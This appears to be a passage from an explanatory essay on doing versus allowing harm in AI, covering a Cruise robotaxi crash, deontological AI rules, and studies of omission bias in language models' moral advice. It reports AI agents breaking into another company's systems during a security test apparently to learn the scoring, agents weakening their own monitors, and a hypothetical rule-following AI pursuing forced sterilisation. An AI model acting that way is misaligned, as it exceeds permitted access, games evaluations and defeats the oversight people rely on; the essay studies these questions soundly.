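Even a fallback can do harm. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but ran into her. Its software misclassified the collision, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Stopping in place would have been much better for her, though in a fast lane or on a level crossing it might have been more dangerous than pulling over.

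Designers can often preserve an innocent option by planning ahead. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs v²/12 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, ignoring reaction time. From 30 metres per second it needs 75 metres, and from 15 it needs less than 19. If it can see only 40 metres of clear road, it should drive no faster than about 22 metres per second. This rule is precise, and a computer can follow it without assigning a value to a pedestrian's life. But the rule slows the car and doesn't protect someone who suddenly appears in front of it.

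For AI systems that write text or operate software, failing at a task is usually a safe fallback. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft published in September for the company's own models, includes a rule based on this. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to a report in THE Journal. The draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

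If a model is required to fail at a task rather than break a rule, it never has to choose between the task and its duties of restraint. A model that can't finish a report without reading files it has no permission to open should hand in an unfinished report. This requirement is much easier to specify than how good a report has to be. But a model that gives up halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave doctors without them, much like a surgeon who walks away after the first cut. The requirement works best if the model notices before it starts that it can't finish the task within the rules.

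### Keeping the rules and still being dangerous

In *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that AIs governed by standard versions of deontology would not be especially safe. He also argues that behaving morally and being safe are different properties, and that an AI could have either without the other. Deontological rules look attractive to AI developers because they are popular, firmly prohibit harm and seem easier to program than a calculation of all consequences.

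One source of danger is the principle that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them. Some philosophers have used it to argue against having children. Seana Shiffrin (1999) imagined a rich man who can share his wealth with islanders only by dropping gold bars from a plane. One bar breaks an islander's arm. The islander ends up richer overall, but the man still seems to have wronged him, because the islander never agreed to the risk. Shiffrin thought parents do something similar when they create a child who will suffer some serious harms and never agreed to be born. She didn't conclude that having children is always wrong, but others have. An AI that agreed with them would have a moral reason to want humanity to die out.

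Such an AI might still be harmless if its rules also forbade it to force anything on anyone, since it could not sterilise people against their will. But it could try to persuade them to be sterilised, or refuse to help with fertility treatment. If its rules allowed exceptions to prevent very great harm, as many deontologists' rules do, it might decide that preventing the suffering of all future generations justified forced sterilisation. On MacAskill and Mogensen's paralysis argument, an AI that took the constraint against harm seriously would fail less dramatically, by refusing to do anything useful.

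D'Alessandro's argument is most persuasive for an AI that works out its own conclusions from general moral principles. It is less persuasive for a fixed list like Dalrymple's, where people would choose the prohibitions because they keep humanity safe, whatever moral theory they fit. D'Alessandro thinks safety should take priority over moral theory when the two conflict.

A fixed list could still leave gaps like the one in Asimov's story. Suppose an AI bought all the farmland around a city from willing sellers and then declined to sell any food. It would cross nobody's boundary, but the people in the city could starve. Dalrymple's night watchman would not allow this, because a citizen's score would also fall if she lacked a basic share of natural resources. That provision protects people where non-interference alone would not, but it is a positive duty, and somebody would have to decide how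 large the share should be.

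## Whether AI models do, and should, treat harming as worse than allowing harm

Besides giving AI models written rules, developers train them on human writing and on people's ratings of their answers, so the models may pick up human habits of judgement that nobody meant to teach them. One such habit is omission bias, the tendency to prefer inaction, or to judge it more leniently, when its results are no better than those of acting.

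### Omission bias in people

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied why many American parents did not vaccinate their children. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) recounts that people preferred not to vaccinate even when not vaccinating carried an equal or greater risk of harm. Critics objected that the decision to vaccinate is too complicated to be a good test.

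Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, used simpler stories. In one, John, a club tennis player, is about to play the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, which Ivan is allergic to. In one version John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. Either way, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins. Participants often rated harmful silence of this kind as less immoral than the recommendation, although John wanted the same outcome in both versions.

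Spranca's participants read all the versions and could compare them. Jamison and colleagues showed each of 313 Americans only one version of each story, and the difference remained. Their participants also thought John did more to cause the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that someone judging a harmful act will be harsher than someone judging the matching omission about 62% of the time. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

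The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. This is hard to reconcile with Quinn's view that blame depends mostly on motive and expected harm. John has the same bad motive in both versions, so Quinn's view gives little reason to blame him less for keeping quiet.

### Advice from language models

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Nine of the dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the other 13, which set the benefits of an action against a moral rule, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

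*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the four models studied (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. A side-constraint gives a reason to hold back only when acting would breach it. The models seem instead to have been reluctant to change anything.

The models' tendency to favor inaction also affected how often they chose the altruistic option. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates her job but helps many people by doing it. In questions like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required a change. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

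A preregistered second study, with 474 people, confirmed the preference for inaction and found that most of the models also tended to answer "no". Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Answering no to "Will you leave the call to help?" means staying on the call, while answering no to "Will you stay on the call rather than help?" means leaving it. Answering no to both is contradictory, and a preference for inaction can't explain it. On everyday problems adapted from Reddit, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

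Both tendencies probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both tendencies, while the version trained only to predict text and a version trained further on data from psychology experiments showed neither. Maier told Dolan that the cause was, paradoxically, the effort to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that developers could remove or strengthen the preference for inaction without intending to.

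### Separating inaction from outcomes

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for instructions, and the driver must decide whether to have him do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the driver must decide whether to stop him.

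A model that favors putting the deer out of its misery answers yes to the first question and no to the second, and one that favors leaving the deer alive does the reverse. A model that answers no to both leaves the deer alive in one version and lets it die in the other, so it can't be choosing by what happens to the deer. Lee and colleagues classify answering no to both as omission bias and yes to both as action bias.

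They tested eight models on 218 such pairs. The number in some of the model names below is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training.

| Model | No both times | Yes both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
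| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

A model that answered yes or no at random would answer no twice in about 25% of the pairs and yes twice in another 25%. The smaller Gemma model answered no twice in 55% of the pairs and yes twice in 1%. In each of the three families, the larger model answered no twice less often than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, leaned towards intervening.

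These percentages are higher than they would be for dilemmas in general. Lee and colleagues had a model answer each dilemma from five philosophical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and kept only the dilemmas on which some of these viewpoints favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models answered no twice in 30% of the selected pairs on average, but in about 17% of pairs drawn at random from the full set. Five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, answered no twice in 6% to 25% of the selected pairs.

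A more serious weakness of the test is that "no" means inaction in both versions of every pair, so a model that tends to answer "no" will appear to favor inaction. Cheung and colleagues had found this tendency in most models. GPT-4o was an exception, according to *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of their paper, and it also had the lowest rate of omission bias among the 13 models that Lee and colleagues tested. One model is weak evidence, but Lee and colleagues' test may partly measure a tendency to answer "no".

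### How far the wording decides the answer

Even smaller changes can alter a model's apparent values. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, and a later researcher turned the scenarios into text for language models. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated this test on LLaMA2-7B-chat with 50,000 scenarios. When they labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2", the model seemed to prefer swerving to continuing ahead, and men to women. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost entirely reversed.

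Oh and Demberg ran their fullest tests on LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small and old model, but they found that minor changes of wording could easily change the preferences of every model they tried. A single percentage for a model's omission bias therefore describes its answers to one set of questions, and another set might give a quite different figure.

Models also differ from one another. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two of OpenAI's models 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and otherwise mostly avoided a clear answer. o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, answered yes 99.2% of the time. Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, gave ChatGPT and Claude 12 dilemmas and found that both switched between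 following rules and pursuing the best outcome, depending on the dilemma.

Thinking for longer seems to weaken models' preference for inaction, but it may also weaken other things, such as their reluctance to recommend pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The same researchers found that GPT-4o never recommended pushing him, whereas o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. When Lee and colleagues told their eight models to think step by step, the average rate of saying no twice fell from 30% to 14%, while the rate of saying yes twice rose from 6% to 14%. Every model except the larger Llama became more consistent, but the rate of saying yes twice also rose for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash.

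Other instructions made the problem worse. Asking models to imagine the situation with the default reversed raised the average rate of saying no twice to 57%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models committed to a cautious first answer and then generated reasons for it.

### When saying no twice is right

Lee and colleagues assume that anyone who applies a moral view consistently will favour the same outcome in both versions of a dilemma. A consequentialist will, but someone who thinks harming is worse than allowing harm need not. In Kamm's case of a trolley with five people on each track, the bystander must not turn the trolley, whichever five it is heading for. Because different people die in each version, refusing both times makes her biased by the test's definition.

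This defence does not cover every pair. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, a woman owes money to a relative. In one version she decides whether to start a repayment, and in the other she decides whether to cancel a bank transfer she has already scheduled. If she decides not to both times, she repays the debt only when the transfer is already scheduled. But repaying a debt is a positive duty, which she breaks by doing nothing, so a belief that harming is worse than allowing harm can't excuse her.

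To find out whether a model really treats harming as worse than allowing harm, researchers would need to vary whether the action harms anyone. A model that respects the distinction should refuse to push a boulder onto one person to save two, but should readily recommend moving it out of everyone's way. Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting broke a rule, which suggests that many would be too reluctant to recommend moving the boulder even when doing so harms no one.

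*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that anyone who wants to correct cognitive biases in language models must first decide which ones, if any, the models should have. For omission bias, this means taking a side in the dispute over whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Training a model to recommend the same outcome whether it came about through action or inaction would remove the woman's excuse for not paying her debt, but it could also teach the model to recommend pushing the man off the footbridge.

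### Why cautious answers do not make a cautious agent

Language models' preference for inaction in these studies is not a side-constraint, so it doesn't show that they will keep their negative duties when they act. To protect people, a prohibition has to hold even when an agent thinks for longer, but an instruction to think step by step reduced the smaller Gemma model's rate of saying no twice from 55% to 10%.

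The studies also asked about imaginary situations, in which the model gives up nothing by saying no. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, may have to abandon its task to stay within its limits. Developers train agents to finish tasks, which may weaken any reluctance the model had as a chatbot.

Agents sometimes exceed their limits. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored. In October, ABC News reported that agents at OpenAI had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. These reports show that a model's answers to trolley problems are poor evidence of what an agent will do with access to a computer network. They don't show that the same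 model gave timid advice but acted recklessly, because the dilemma studies tested different models.

A preference for inaction could even cause an agent to do harm. Suppose an agent has scheduled the deletion of some old files and then discovers that a hospital still needs them. If it prefers not to act, it will let the deletion go ahead, much like the poisoner who says nothing as the victim drinks the tea.

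### Which reasons apply to machines

Even if developers could give an AI any dispositions they liked, they would still have to decide whether it should treat harming as worse than allowing harm. The reasons for the distinction rest partly on the victim and partly on the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on doing and allowing, Kamm pointed out in 2020 that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can. Reasons based on that status therefore arguably apply to machines too. But reasons based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experiences.

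Suppose a delivery robot takes Bob's place on the mountain road, where a boulder is rolling towards Victor. The robot could stop the boulder by parking in its path, but this would destroy the robot. Bob was allowed to drive on because he would otherwise have died of his snakebite. The robot has no life to lose and no plans of its own, so it lacks his reason for not helping. It is still under the same constraint against harming. If the boulder is blocking the road instead, the robot may not push it onto Victor, however urgent its delivery, because Victor's body belongs to him whether a person or a machine does the pushing.

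The robot's owner may still have a reason for it not to help. On Woollard's account, people need some say over how others use their belongings, which would include their robots. The owner probably has to accept the loss of a robot to save Victor's life, just as Bob has to drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital even if doing so damages his car. But the owner doesn't have to lend the robot to every neighbour with a heavy bag. If Kamm is right about machines, the robot's permission not to help comes from its owner's rights and extends no further than they do.

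The owner's rights also limit how much an AI may give. An AI agent that can use a customer's bank account could send $5,000 to a malaria charity and expect to save about one life, but doing so without her permission would be taking her money. An AI that owns nothing can hardly help anyone without using somebody's electricity, money or equipment, so its duty not to take things will often prevent it from helping. An AI that controlled vast resources to which nobody else had a claim could not refuse for that reason, and it would have little other excuse because it has no life of its own to protect.

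Even if a machine has such a strong duty to help, the victim-based reasons count against its behaving like Asimov's ordinary robots, which dragged people away from risks they had chosen to take. If people have authority over their own bodies, a robot that drags a willing worker out of weak radiation violates that authority, even if the purpose is to protect the worker.

Kamm's point is about machines without experiences. If an AI had experiences and cared how its own existence went, it might have a claim like Bob's to spend some of its time on its own projects. Victor would be just as well protected against the boulder whether or not the AI was like this.

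### Designers and users

People still make most of the decisions about what a machine does. Barabadi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend not to treat AI systems as true moral agents and instead blame the humans who designed them for harm. That raises the question of whether a company does harm or merely allows it when its product fails to help. Woollard argued in 2023 that the answer for designers and users depends partly on norms and conventions that societies have yet to establish.

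Her treatment of the actor who fails to turn up depends on what people presuppose, which suggests how a convention could matter. Suppose a company sells a device that monitors elderly people at home, and one of them collapses and dies because the device doesn't call an ambulance. If people presuppose that such devices call for help, the missing call could be part of a harmful sequence, and the company may have done harm. If everyone knows that the devices only keep records for a doctor to read later, the company seems only to have allowed the death, even though the software could be identical in both cases.

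This would let companies escape some of their negative duties by getting everyone used to unreliable products. Blair's objection about the bombs that consume oxygen applies here too, since a harm is still a harm when people have grown used to it. A law specifying what a monitoring device must do would be better than relying on what customers come to expect. The company would then know what it had to provide, much as the farmers knew from the Colorado court's ruling whose water they had to leave alone.

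The question also arises for users, who may be able to stop an agent after it starts doing something harmful. A user might see an agent breaking into another company's systems and let it continue because he wants the results. If Quinn is right about the passenger who lets the train run on, this user does the harm himself. On the same view, he merely allows the harm if he fails to stop the agent for some other reason and would have been glad for somebody else to stop it.
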